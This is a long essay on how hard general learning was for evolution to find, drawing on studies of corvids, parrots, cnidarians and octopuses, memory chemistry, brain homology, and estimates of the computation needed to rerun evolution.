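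Genetic studies also give conflicting results. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, tested 40 wild New Zealand robins and estimated that inherited differences account for about 4% of the variation in spatial memory, with a plausible range of 0 to 14%. They contrast this with a study of 42 mountain chickadees, in which about ten places in the genome accounted for 87% of the variation. A sample that small can easily produce an exaggerated figure. The low estimate for robins doesn't rule out past selection, because strong selection can remove the genetic differences it acts on. People have two legs for genetic reasons, for example, but most differences in leg number are due to accidents.

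Even if the specialists are right about all of this, food-storing birds do not show that the search was long. The differences appeared within one family of birds, and in cowbirds within one genus, so they took only a small part of the time since birds and mammals separated. The basic memory system seems to be much older. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* reports that tufted titmice and zebra finches, like rats and mice, have place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. Selection probably adjusted this inherited system for each way of life.

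According to Brodin, the member of the tit family best at solving unfamiliar problems is the great tit, which does not store food as the specialists do. In Britain, great tits and blue tits learned to open milk bottles for the cream, and according to one analysis, they invented the trick independently in at least 89 places. Brodin suspects a trade-off, since a small bird in winter has little energy to spare for extra brain tissue. So a prior that helps one kind of learning may even weaken general learning.

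### How many generations the search had

The time available limits any search. About 320 million years separate the last common ancestor of birds and mammals from a living crow. Nobody knows the average generation length along that line, which passes through small reptiles and dinosaurs. Small lizards can breed at a year old, crows usually take two years or more, and some dinosaurs may have needed ten. An average of three years would give about 107 million generations, one year would give 320 million, and ten years would give 32 million, so a reasonable estimate is 100 million, give or take a factor of three. The earlier date suggested by the Australian footprints would raise that estimate by only slightly more than a tenth.

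This number is an upper limit on successive rounds of selection, and the crow's intelligence may have required far fewer. Over the same period, selection also produced feathers and flight, adapted defences to evolving parasites and removed harmful mutations. If one generation in a thousand contributed an improvement in learning, there were about 100,000 improvements, and if one in a million did, there were about 100. The number of generations can't be used to decide between these fractions. A useful learning rule may also have appeared early and only been preserved in later generations.

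*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence happened during evolution, because life has evolved for nearly four billion years while a child becomes remarkably intelligent in only a few. This comes close to treating an upper limit on the search for intelligence as a measure of it. But for most of that time, no organism had a nervous system, and selection was acting on traits such as how cells obtain energy.

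### What it would cost to rerun evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. They start from the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, and count neurons instead of animals because most of the computation would go into simulating what each brain does. The world has about 10^19 insects. With 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Fitting a billion years into a one-year run means simulating these neurons a billion times faster than real time.

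The largest uncertainty is how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per neuron per second, and a highly detailed one could take around 10 billion. A model that treats groups of neurons together might take only one operation per neuron per second.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Speed-up to fit a billion years into one | 10^9 | 10^9 |
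| Operations per neuron per second | 1 | 10^10 |
| Product, in operations per second | 10^34 | 10^44 |
| Range given by Shulman and Bostrom | 10^31 | 10^44 |

The high figure agrees with the inputs, but the low one is a thousand times too small. A total of 10^31 would imply that a neuron takes only one operation every thousand seconds. The error may come from dividing by the same factor of a thousand twice, and it affects one of the paper's comparisons. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would raise 10^16 to roughly 10^31, which almost reaches the printed low estimate but is a thousand times smaller than the corrected one.

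In 2026, the fastest scientific supercomputers exceed 10^18 operations per second. AI chips gain speed by calculating less precisely. Ten million of them at 10^16 operations per second each would reach 10^23, a generous guess for all the AI chips in the world. That is still 10^11 times too slow for the corrected low estimate and 10^21 times too slow for the high one. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste, for instance by testing for intelligence directly, but they cannot say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 10 would nearly close the gap at the low end, and saving 25 would close it even at the high end.

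The estimate is far too broad for the crow, since most of the neurons in it belong to insects. Suppose instead that the crow's line always consisted of a million animals with 100 million neurons each. At one operation per neuron per second, repeating its 320 million years in one year would take about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, which is within the generous guess for today's AI chips. The population and brain size are invented, and the calculation leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. It also includes only the line known to have led to the crow. A real search would have to include the lines that did not lead to intelligence, and the number of those lines is the point in dispute.

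### Whether specific priors are necessary or only save time

An animal may learn faster because of a specific prior and still be able to learn without it. Zador's own account is consistent with this. He describes innate wiring as a scaffold for rapid learning. Young rats, for example, form place cells the first time they explore outside the nest but still have to learn each new place. He also suggests that the small size of the genome may favour general rules over specific ones, and points to the similar wiring of the visual and auditory parts of the cortex.

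Pigeons with a damaged hippocampus provide some evidence. Sherry describes a task in which pigeons had to collect peas from eight cups without going back to the empty ones. Normal birds mastered it in an average of seven sessions, while the damaged birds took 35. Macphail reports that young pigeons with this damage learned to find their way home from unfamiliar places if they could fly around freely first, but not if they grew up in an aviary. In both cases, more experience made up for the damage.

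It did not always do so. In another task Macphail describes, pigeons had to use the sun's position to work out which of eight cups contained food. Normal birds learned this in about eight sessions, while birds with a damaged hippocampus showed little sign of learning after 20. They may have needed more time, or the task may have required something that no other part of the brain could supply. Such damage is also a crude test, since it removes a whole region, including any priors it contains, but leaves priors elsewhere in the brain intact. Experiments that control what newborn animals see and do can separate innate priors from learning more cleanly.

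A wild animal that learns slowly may fare little better than one that can't learn at all. A chickadee that took five times as long to learn to find its stored food might starve in its first winter. Selection would then preserve a prior that speeds up this learning, even if a bird with unlimited food and a longer life could learn without it.

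## The case that the common ancestors had already done much of the search

The hippocampal memory system may be only one part of the learning ability that birds and mammals inherited. On this view, crows, apes and octopuses needed little further search to evolve general learning, because evolution had already done an extensive search in their ancestors.

Suppose that the first 25 of the 30 yes-or-no settings form a useful unit by themselves and the last five improve on it. Finding the unit by blind trial takes about 34 million attempts (2 to the power 25), but an ancestor has to find it only once. Each descendant lineage then needs about 32 attempts to find the last five. A biologist who compared the descendants would see several quick successes but no trace of the ancestor's 34 million attempts.

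### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative" in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He called this a null hypothesis, meaning one to accept until evidence contradicts it. If he was right, fish and crows learn equally well, and the simplest explanation is that both inherited the ability from the first vertebrates, about 500 million years ago. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), Macphail also thought that intelligent behaviour consists mostly of forming associations, that the mechanisms of learning are general rather than adapted to each species, and that humans differ because only they have a built-in device for language.

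Species perform very differently in the laboratory. Macphail attributed this to contextual variables, which are features of an experiment that affect the result but have nothing to do with intelligence. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had introduced the idea in 1965, when fish failed to improve at tasks in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. The fish might have lacked the ability, or might have been less hungry than the other animals or less attracted to the reward.

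Macphail's best support comes from pigeons. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews experiments in which an animal sees a sample and then has to choose the matching one of two pictures. The researchers then switch to new pictures to test whether the animal has learned to choose whatever matches or has only memorised the original displays. Infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new pictures. Early experiments with pigeons found no such transfer, or found it only where the birds could have succeeded in some other way.

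Two changes to the procedure enabled pigeons to match new pictures. In one study, pigeons that had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared could do this, while those that pecked once or not at all could not. In another study, 20 pecks were not enough for birds trained with only two pictures, but were enough for birds trained with three. Two pictures produce only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three produce twelve. With both changes, pigeons did as well as monkeys and failed the same version of the test, though the monkeys had needed neither change.

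Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ only in degree, mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the task. This concedes a lot to Macphail's critics, because nobody arranges problems for pigeons in the wild. The pigeons' tendency to treat the whole display as one picture is a prior, and monkeys seem to have a different one. The experiments are therefore consistent with an old, shared ability to learn and later priors that affect when each species uses it.

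Most published replies to Macphail were hostile, and one called his hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". A more serious objection is that nobody can list every contextual variable, so a defender can always attribute a difference between species to another one. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to the hypothesis but accepts that it may be impossible to disprove. Some evidence also contradicts it. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, monkeys and other primates learn to sort pictures faster when only one feature matters and selective attention can help, but pigeons do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from recent work on birds that species differ in intelligence and that some of their behaviour involves more than association.

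The literal claim of no differences is therefore doubtful, but the weaker claim that vertebrates share a basic system of associative learning is much safer. Neither claim covers octopuses, so anything they and vertebrates both inherited must come from an older common ancestor.

### Learning without a brain

Jellyfish, sea anemones and corals are cnidarians, the closest relatives of the bilaterians. If they can learn by association, the ability may be older than the split between the two groups, and older than brains. In 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reported that attempts to show such learning in cnidarians had mostly failed. Two experiments published in 2023 were more successful.

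In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) trained starlet sea anemones, which have a nerve net and no eyes but can sense light. A brief six-volt shock near the mouth makes the animal pull in its tentacles and shorten its body. One group received a light and a shock together 20 times over 50 minutes. A second group received them at different times, a third received only the light and a fourth only the shock. Ten minutes later, the researchers turned on the light alone for a minute and counted how many of the 36 animals in each group retracted.

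| Group | Animals that retracted at the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

The animals that received the light and shock at different times had as many shocks as the paired group, so the shocks alone cannot explain why the paired group reacted so much more often. In a further test with more than 80 animals per group, software measured the retractions, and the difference was smaller, 49% against 24%, partly because the software ignored slight movements. The experiments show learning over ten minutes but not how long the memory lasts.

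The other experiment used Caribbean box jellyfish, which hunt among mangrove roots that can damage their soft bodies. They judge how far away a root is by how dark it looks against the water. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) explains that rain, algae and waves change this relationship from day to day, so the animals have to keep relearning it. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey stripes on the wall. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that the jellyfish at first swam into the wall 1.8 times a minute, as if the stripes were distant roots. After about seven minutes, they hit it 0.78 times a minute, and their average distance from it had grown from 2.5 cm to 3.6 cm.

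A box jellyfish has four clusters of nerve cells, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. Researchers cut off some clusters and showed them pale bars while giving them weak electric pulses to simulate collisions. The clusters began to respond to bars they had previously ignored, sending the signals that normally make a jellyfish turn away. Their responses did not change when the bars and pulses came separately, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*.

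These isolated clusters are better evidence than the tank experiment. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that the 12 jellyfish were too few and varied too much to convince him. The learning may also depend on a very specific prior, since the jellyfish only have to adjust one distance cue that their species has always used. Evolution seems less likely to have prepared the anemones to link a light with a shock.

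It is unclear whether cnidarians and bilaterians inherited associative learning from their common ancestor. Botton-Amiot thinks the ancestor of anemones and jellyfish could perhaps learn, while the evolutionary biologist Nagayasu Nakanishi suggests that learning may have evolved several times. Living cnidarians are poor stand-ins for ancient ones, since *Revisiting nerve nets* describes the most advanced jellyfish nets as highly evolved systems for swimming and catching prey. But either answer counts against the idea that each lineage needed a long search for associative learning. If the lineages inherited it, they did not need to search for it, and if it evolved several times, even a few thousand neurons were enough for it.

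### The chemistry of memory

Nakanishi proposes comparing the cellular and molecular mechanisms of learning in different animals, because similar mechanisms would suggest common ancestry. Biologists have already done much of this work for molluscs and vertebrates.

The neuroscientist Eric Kandel and his colleagues studied *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when touched. After a shock to the tail, the slug responds more strongly to touch. The shock makes certain neurons release serotonin onto the sensory neurons that detect touch. Serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule, inside the sensory neurons, and cyclic AMP activates an enzyme called protein kinase A. For minutes afterward, the enzyme makes each sensory neuron release more of its chemical signal in response to touch. Repeated shocks also send the enzyme into the cell's nucleus, where it activates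 CREB, a protein that switches on genes. The neuron then grows new connections, which can last for days or weeks.

The same chain can store an association. If a touch activates a sensory neuron just before the shock, calcium enters the neuron and makes it produce more cyclic AMP in response to serotonin. Its connections therefore strengthen more than those of its inactive neighbours.

Lasting memory in mice relies on many of the same molecules. Mice with a defect in CREB can remember where they received a shock shortly after training, but they remember it poorly the next day. Botton-Amiot and colleagues describe the mechanisms of memory as remarkably similar across bilaterians, but they do not know whether anemones use cyclic AMP and CREB in the same way. Biologists still disagree about what serotonin and dopamine do in cnidarians.

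Molluscs and vertebrates both use the chain from cyclic AMP through protein kinase A to CREB in forming memories, but this similarity is weaker evidence of inherited learning than it seems. Cyclic AMP is far older than neurons, and bacteria use it to respond to a shortage of sugar. Liver cells use the whole chain to control glucose production. Molluscs and vertebrates could therefore have inherited a general way of turning brief signals into lasting changes in a cell, and separately begun using it for memory. Even if they inherited its use in memory, the chemistry supplies only part of a learning rule. The rest of the brain determines which neurons should connect and which events should count as a reward.

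### The dispute over deep homology

Deep homology means that very different structures in distantly related species develop under the control of the same inherited genes. Some biologists think the learning centres of vertebrates, insects and worms are related in this way.

In 2010, Tomer and colleagues compared the vertebrate pallium with the mushroom bodies of *Platynereis*, a marine segmented worm. Mushroom bodies are paired brain centres also found in insects, which use them to form associative memories, especially of smells. The team combined images of 36 two-day-old larvae into an average brain and mapped where particular genes were active, according to the Node, a website for developmental biologists. The mushroom bodies and the pallium developed in corresponding positions and produced similar types of neuron. The team concluded that both descend from a centre in the last common ancestor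 of segmented worms and vertebrates. That animal was also the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates, so the octopus line would have started with a simple learning centre too.

Strausfeld and Hirth (2013), in *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia*, made a similar case about the circuits that choose actions. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the vertebrate forebrain that help select and release movements, and the central complex has a comparable role in insects. Both develop from corresponding parts of the embryo under a shared genetic programme, and both use inhibitory circuits that dopamine adjusts. Supporters of this view argue that nobody has explained how convergence could produce so many detailed similarities.

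Northcutt (2012), in *Evolution of Centralized Nervous Systems*, objects to inferring ancestral nervous systems from two or three distantly related species. He instead compared nervous systems across the animal family tree. Of the eight phyla (major groups) that contain 99% of living animal species, only four have members with brains. In the simplest reconstruction, the bilaterian ancestor had a diffuse nerve net, and brains evolved at least four times. If the ancestor had a complex brain, 23 of about 30 phyla must have lost or simplified it, in at least 11 separate events.

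This count favours separate origins only if brains are not much easier to lose than to gain. Suppose a lineage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining a brain. Four gains then have a probability of one in a trillion, and one gain followed by 11 losses is more likely if each loss has a chance above about 15%. If the chance of a gain is one in a million, that threshold falls to about 2%. The harder brains are to evolve, the stronger the case for a single origin, so Northcutt's count alone cannot show that brains evolve easily.

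In *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords* (2018), Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues looked in nine species for the bands of gene activity that appear along the nerve cords of vertebrates, flies and *Platynereis*. Another annelid, *Owenia*, has the same kind of nerve cord as *Platynereis* but lacks the matching bands. The larvae of two brachiopods, shelled animals that resemble clams, have similar bands with no consistent relation to their nerves. A ribbon worm came closer to the vertebrate arrangement. Martín-Durán and colleagues think several lineages most likely assembled old groups of interacting genes into similar patterns separately.

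Their evidence concerns nerve cords in the trunk, so it does not directly refute claims about learning centres in the head. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* offers a more direct objection to Tomer and colleagues. Several groups of annelids, including one that branched off early, have no comparable mushroom bodies, which suggests these centres arose within the annelids. If so, the ancestor shared with vertebrates did not have them.

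The case is stronger for the embryonic region from which brains grow. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* reports that twelve genes are expressed in similar arrangements at the front of the developing nervous system in beetles and vertebrates, and argues that convergence is unlikely to explain this. An ancestor could have had this arrangement without having a centre for learning. Even if it had one, octopuses enlarged their clusters of neurons independently, according to Northcutt. Chitons and some other early-branching molluscs have only simple clusters joined by cords.

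### What eyes suggest about learning

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes separately, but many of the parts came from their common ancestor. In an octopus's eye, the light-detecting cells face the incoming light. In a vertebrate's eye they face away from it, and the nerve fibres leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. The vertebrate retina grows out of the brain, while the octopus retina grows from the outer layer of the embryo's head. But both eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins the common ancestor already had, and both use the gene PAX6 as they develop.

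In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of this gene in parts of fruit fly larvae that don't normally become eyes, and the adult flies had extra eyes on their legs and wings. These were compound fly eyes rather than mouse eyes, so the gene can start eye development without determining the eye's design. Box jellyfish seem to use a related gene, PaxB, instead. *Cubozoan genome illuminates functional diversification of opsins and photoreceptor evolution* describes the jellyfish's larger eyes as similar in overall design to vertebrate eyes, with a lens, a retina and the same general type of light-detecting cell.

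Once the parts exist, an eye may not take long to evolve. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled the change from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to a camera-like eye as a series of many small improvements. They estimated that it would take fewer than 400,000 generations, even under weak selection. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 100 million generations between the bird-mammal ancestor and a living crow. But the model started with working light-sensitive cells and left out the brain circuits that an animal needs to use an image.

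Similarly, for the third position to hold, connections that change with experience and a way to learn simple associations must have been hard to find, while arranging them into the brain of a crow or an octopus must have been comparatively easy. Nobody has an estimate for learning like Nilsson and Pelger's for eyes. Their estimate depends on every small gain in sharpness being useful, and it is not known whether brains can get from simple conditioning to solving unfamiliar problems by small, useful steps.

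### Two very different ancestors

The ancestor of birds and mammals already had most of the major divisions of the vertebrate brain. *Five Breakthroughs* reports a consensus that at least five structures appeared with the vertebrates, including the pallium, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. The main evidence is that living vertebrates share these structures and the connections between them. Even lampreys, jawless fish whose line branched off very early, have the same basic plan.

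Their cells are also similar. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (He, Streelman and Qiu, 2026) compared gene activity in about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from the sea lamprey to humans. Cells of the same type in different species generally differed less than cells of different types. The main neurons of the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia, formed recognisable groups across species, including two types with different dopamine receptors.

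In mammals, dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected. The dopamine strengthens recently active connections in the striatum, which makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did. Dopamine probably had this role in the bird-mammal ancestor too, because birds and mammals share the circuits involved, though similar cells do not prove it. Crows and apes would then have inherited a working system for learning by trial and error, along with a pallium that could supply it with information. Their common ancestor also passed on much of the gene regulation that builds both brains.

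The wormlike ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had far less. It had neurons, synapses and the chemistry to change those synapses, and it could probably learn simple associations. Dopamine also guides learning in fruit flies, so this ancestor may have had some form of reward signal. It had no pallium or basal ganglia, though it may have had simple forerunners of them if Tomer, Strausfeld and their colleagues are right.

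More advanced learning probably came later. *Consciousness*, a 2025 paper on the evolution of awareness, discusses "unlimited associative learning", which includes learning about new combinations of stimuli and building on earlier lessons. All vertebrates tested so far can do this, as can some arthropods and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The paper dates the brain structures behind it to the Cambrian in vertebrates and arthropods, and to about 250 million years later in cephalopods. It infers that this kind of learning evolved two or three times: once in cephalopods, and once or twice in vertebrates and arthropods, depending on whether those two groups inherited it from a common ancestor.

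Octopuses are a stronger test than birds because their abilities cannot come from the brain plan that crows and apes share. If octopuses are also good general learners, whatever all three lineages needed for this must either have been present in their wormlike common ancestor or have evolved separately in the octopus line.

Clams and snails descend from the same worm as octopuses, but most of them never evolved large brains. Their inheritance was evidently not enough by itself, although their ways of life may also have given them little use for more intelligence. The octopus line had more than 550 million years to evolve whatever else was needed, so the intelligence of octopuses alone cannot show whether the additional search was short or long.

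## How general the learning of corvids, parrots and cephalopods is

All three positions assume that crows, parrots and octopuses learn in a general way. This needs checking, because some of their learning may be specialized. A chickadee that remembers where it hid a seed, for example, is doing what its ancestors did, perhaps with the help of a prior that is useful for little else. Better evidence comes from testing whether animals can solve problems their species never meets in the wild, and whether they can apply what they have learned to new materials.

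### Ravens that save a tool for later

Scrub-jays, members of the crow family, store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast. Critics argued that because jays habitually hoard food, this may be an adaptation for storing it rather than a general ability to plan. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on two tasks unrelated to hoarding, tool use and bartering. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter.

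Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, a raven learned in five trials that a stone of a certain size would release food from an apparatus, and had the chance to find out that other objects would not. The next day, it saw the loaded apparatus but had no stone, and the researchers then took the apparatus away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after the bird chose. In the barter task, the ravens learned over 35 trials to trade a token for food. They later chose from similar trays, held out by someone who had never traded with them.

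Other tests lengthened the wait to 17 hours or added a small treat that the bird could eat at once instead of taking the tool or token.

| Test | Chose the tool | Chose the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17-hour wait | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15-minute wait, treat on the tray | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| No wait, treat on the tray | 100% | 100% | 20% |

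The ravens usually went on to use what they had saved. One female worked out on her ninth trial how to open the apparatus without the stone, so the researchers had to leave her out of the later tool tests. The birds did want the treat, since they took it every time the tray held neither tool nor token.

The ravens also chose correctly on all eight first trials (three birds did both tasks, and two did one each). Random choices among four objects would produce that result about once in 65,000 attempts. The birds therefore did not learn what to choose during the test, though they could have learned it in training. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as apes and barter better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees.

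### The associative explanation

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, replied that the experiment "does not demonstrate planning" and called for studies that explicitly test other explanations. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, had already worked out one such explanation, associative learning, by putting simulated ravens through the same training and tests.

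A simulated raven has two kinds of memory. One stores *v*, the value of an action in a given situation, such as picking up a token from a tray. The other stores *w*, the value of an object or situation in itself. After each action, both values move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

change in *v* = α × (*u* + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = α × (*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of what came next and *w*′ is its learned value. Food has an inborn value, but a token doesn't. The learning rate α is 0.2, so each experience closes a fifth of the gap. The person who trades becomes valuable because trading leads to food, and the token becomes valuable because taking it leads to that person. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they pair a click with food until the click itself works as a reward.

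Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and the small treat a value of 2. If learned values start at zero, and we ignore the small penalty Lind attached to each action, the token is worth about 3 after eight training trials and almost 6 after 35. A bird that usually takes the more valuable object will then prefer the token to the treat, without imagining the trade. A wait of 17 hours makes little difference, because the learned values are long-term memories.

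Like the real ravens, the simulated ones chose well at first, did worse when the treat was added, and were nearly perfect when the wait was removed. Kabadayi and Osvath had taken the real ravens' perfect scores without a wait as evidence that ravens consider how far off a reward is. But that test came last, after dozens of rewarded choices, and a correct choice in it led to food immediately.

The match was not exact. The simulated birds chose the tool less often than the real ravens did, and in the barter task they hardly ever took the treat, which the real ravens took about a quarter of the time. Lind also had to guess how much the ravens valued each food, because nobody had measured it. The simulation therefore shows only that associative learning could have produced the behaviour, and Lind claims no more than this.

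A simpler version of the model, without *w*, failed. Its simulated ravens increasingly took the treat, because picking up a token never brought food immediately. So the raven results do rule out the most basic kind of conditioning.

Lind's full model also reproduced the main results of a 2006 experiment in which bonobos and orangutans saved tools for up to 14 hours. The simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as the real apes had. The apes had received less training and had no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. Some of the ravens' apparent lead may therefore come from differences in training. But ravens and apes remain similar under either explanation.

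Later results from New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, are harder to explain by a fixed value attached to one object. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), a crow saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The best tool changed from one test to another because the apparatus did, and the crows picked the tool that suited the apparatus they had just seen. An association could still explain this if the sight of each apparatus had become a cue for its own tool.

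*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* looked for evidence that crows decide what to do before they start. After excluding every trial in which a crow carried its tool to one apparatus, inspected it and moved on to another, it found that two crows went straight to the correct apparatus in 12 of 14 trials and 14 of 18 trials. Both birds had already done well in the full experiment, so their scores show what some crows can do rather than what is typical. Findings on planning also vary across the crow family. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays failed the breakfast test that scrub-jays had passed, and some of the planning results have failed to replicate.

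A different experiment could test whether a raven chooses a token for its stored value or because it foresees the trade. Suppose a raven learns to trade tokens for meat and later finds, with no token in sight, that the trader now has only stale bread. If the bird relies on stored value, it should still choose the token the next time it sees a tray, but if it anticipates the trade, it should lose interest in the token at once. Researchers would have to run this test without rewards so that the bird could not learn the token's new value during it.

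### Why a simple explanation helps the "easy" position

Learning is general if it can solve a wide range of problems, whatever its mechanism. No ancestor of the ravens traded tokens with people, so if ravens can learn to do so through stored values alone, their learning is still general. An associative explanation therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that general learning evolved in birds.

The explanation also requires fewer specially evolved abilities. Lind's learner needs two rules for updating memory, some inborn rewards and a tendency to vary its behaviour. Lind notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates are capable of both kinds of learning that the model combines. If the model is right, ravens and apes did not each have to evolve a special system for imagining the future. If it is wrong and they do have such systems, those systems probably evolved separately, since Kabadayi and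 Osvath think it unlikely that the common ancestor of birds and mammals could plan in this way. Scepticism about animal planning therefore fits the view that general learning evolves easily.

They support the third position just as much. If nearly all animals have this kind of learning, the simplest explanation may be that they inherited it from a common ancestor, and evolution can still take a long time to find a short rule. The model also does not explain why ravens do so much better than most birds. Lind would look for the answer in animals' physical abilities, curiosity, motivation and attention. All of these can be priors, and evolution may have had to search for good ones separately in each lineage.

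The programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess are weaker evidence for Lind's model than they seem. Lind cites them because AI researchers built them with similar learning rules, but they also search ahead through possible moves before choosing one, which Lind's model cannot do. Their success therefore doesn't show what stored values can achieve alone.

### Young ravens and a test battery made for apes

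Ravens have also been tested on abilities other than planning. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 tasks adapted from a battery for primates, and compared their scores with those of chimpanzees and orangutans from an earlier study. In one task, the experimenter shook a cup so that the food inside rattled. In another, a bird had to choose between an intact strip of cloth with food on its far end and a strip with a gap in the middle. Other tasks tested counting, following food as it moved between cups, and using a person's gaze or pointing finger to find it. The ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one stopped cooperating during the second round.

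The ravens did best on quantity tasks and worst on spatial ones. They did about as well as the apes on quantities and at judging what a person was trying to do, slightly worse on causal and communication tasks, and clearly worse on spatial tasks. The spatial result is odd because ravens fly acrobatically and retrieve hidden food. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the reward.

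Eight birds are too few to show that two species perform equally well, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance in so small a sample. Some of the tasks also measure less than their labels suggest. Pika and colleagues warn that following someone's gaze, which the battery counts under "theory of mind", is not the same as understanding another mind.

The ravens did as well at four months as at sixteen. Either they had learned very quickly or much of the ability matured with little learning, and the results fit both explanations. With half a dozen trials for many problems, the battery mostly measures what an animal can already do rather than how it learns something new. One experimenter also did most of the testing in the first two rounds and another in the last two, which makes small changes with age hard to detect.

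Four parrot species, including the African grey, did much worse on the same kind of battery, scoring at about chance level on every group of tasks. Other experiments, however, have shown grey parrots to be capable learners. The ravens' testers had raised them by hand, but the parrots' testers had not. This is the sort of contextual variable Macphail had in mind, and it makes the battery a poor way to rank species. The ravens' good scores may also depend partly on an unusually close relationship with the experimenters.

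### Kea and the odds of a good token

Kea, parrots from the mountains of New Zealand, have done much better in tests designed around one ability. In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) tested whether six kea could judge probabilities. The birds could exchange black tokens for food, but not orange ones. An experimenter took one token from each of two transparent jars, hiding one in each fist, and the kea chose a hand. A bird passed if it chose the hand more likely to hold a black token in at least 15 of its first 20 trials, a result that guessing would produce about 2% of the time.

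| What the jars had in common | Better jar (black : orange) | Worse jar (black : orange) | Kea that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total | 100 : 20 | 20 : 100 | 3 of 6 |
| Same number of black tokens | 20 : 4 | 20 : 100 | 4 of 6 |
| Same number of orange tokens | 57 : 63 | 3 : 63 | 6 of 6 |

The kea seem to have used proportions. A bird that looked only for the most black tokens would fail the middle test, and one that only avoided the most orange tokens would fail the last, as capuchin monkeys do.

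Bastos and Taylor then put a barrier halfway down each jar, so that the experimenter could reach only the tokens above it. Each jar held 40 tokens of each colour, but the mixture above the barrier differed between jars. Five of the six kea passed both versions of this test. In a final experiment, the birds watched one person look into a mostly orange jar and always pick out a black token. Another person took black tokens without looking from a mostly black jar. When both people then drew from evenly mixed jars, three of the six kea preferred the person who had picked black tokens on purpose.

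A few months later, Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Addendum*, reported that tokens had sometimes been visible between the experimenter's fingers. Coders checking the videos frame by frame found this in 10 of the 432 trials they could check. Replacing or removing those trials, and an equivalent share of the rest, did not change how many kea passed each test. In a more reassuring new control, both jars held equal numbers of black and orange tokens, but one hand always held a black token and the other an orange one. If the experimenters had been giving the answer away through posture or breathing, the kea should have picked the black token, but none did so more often than chance.

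The controls show that the kea paid attention to the jars, but not that they understood chance. Between tests, they trained until they chose correctly 17 times out of 20, which took an average of 120 trials for the first problem. A bird could pass all three tests in the table by choosing the jar that looked blacker overall, and could pass the barrier test by looking only at the upper part of each jar. Even the final experiment may have an associative explanation. In standard models of conditioning, a surprising reward produces more learning than an expected one. A black token from a mostly orange jar is surprising, so the kea could come to prefer the person who drew it for that reason alone.

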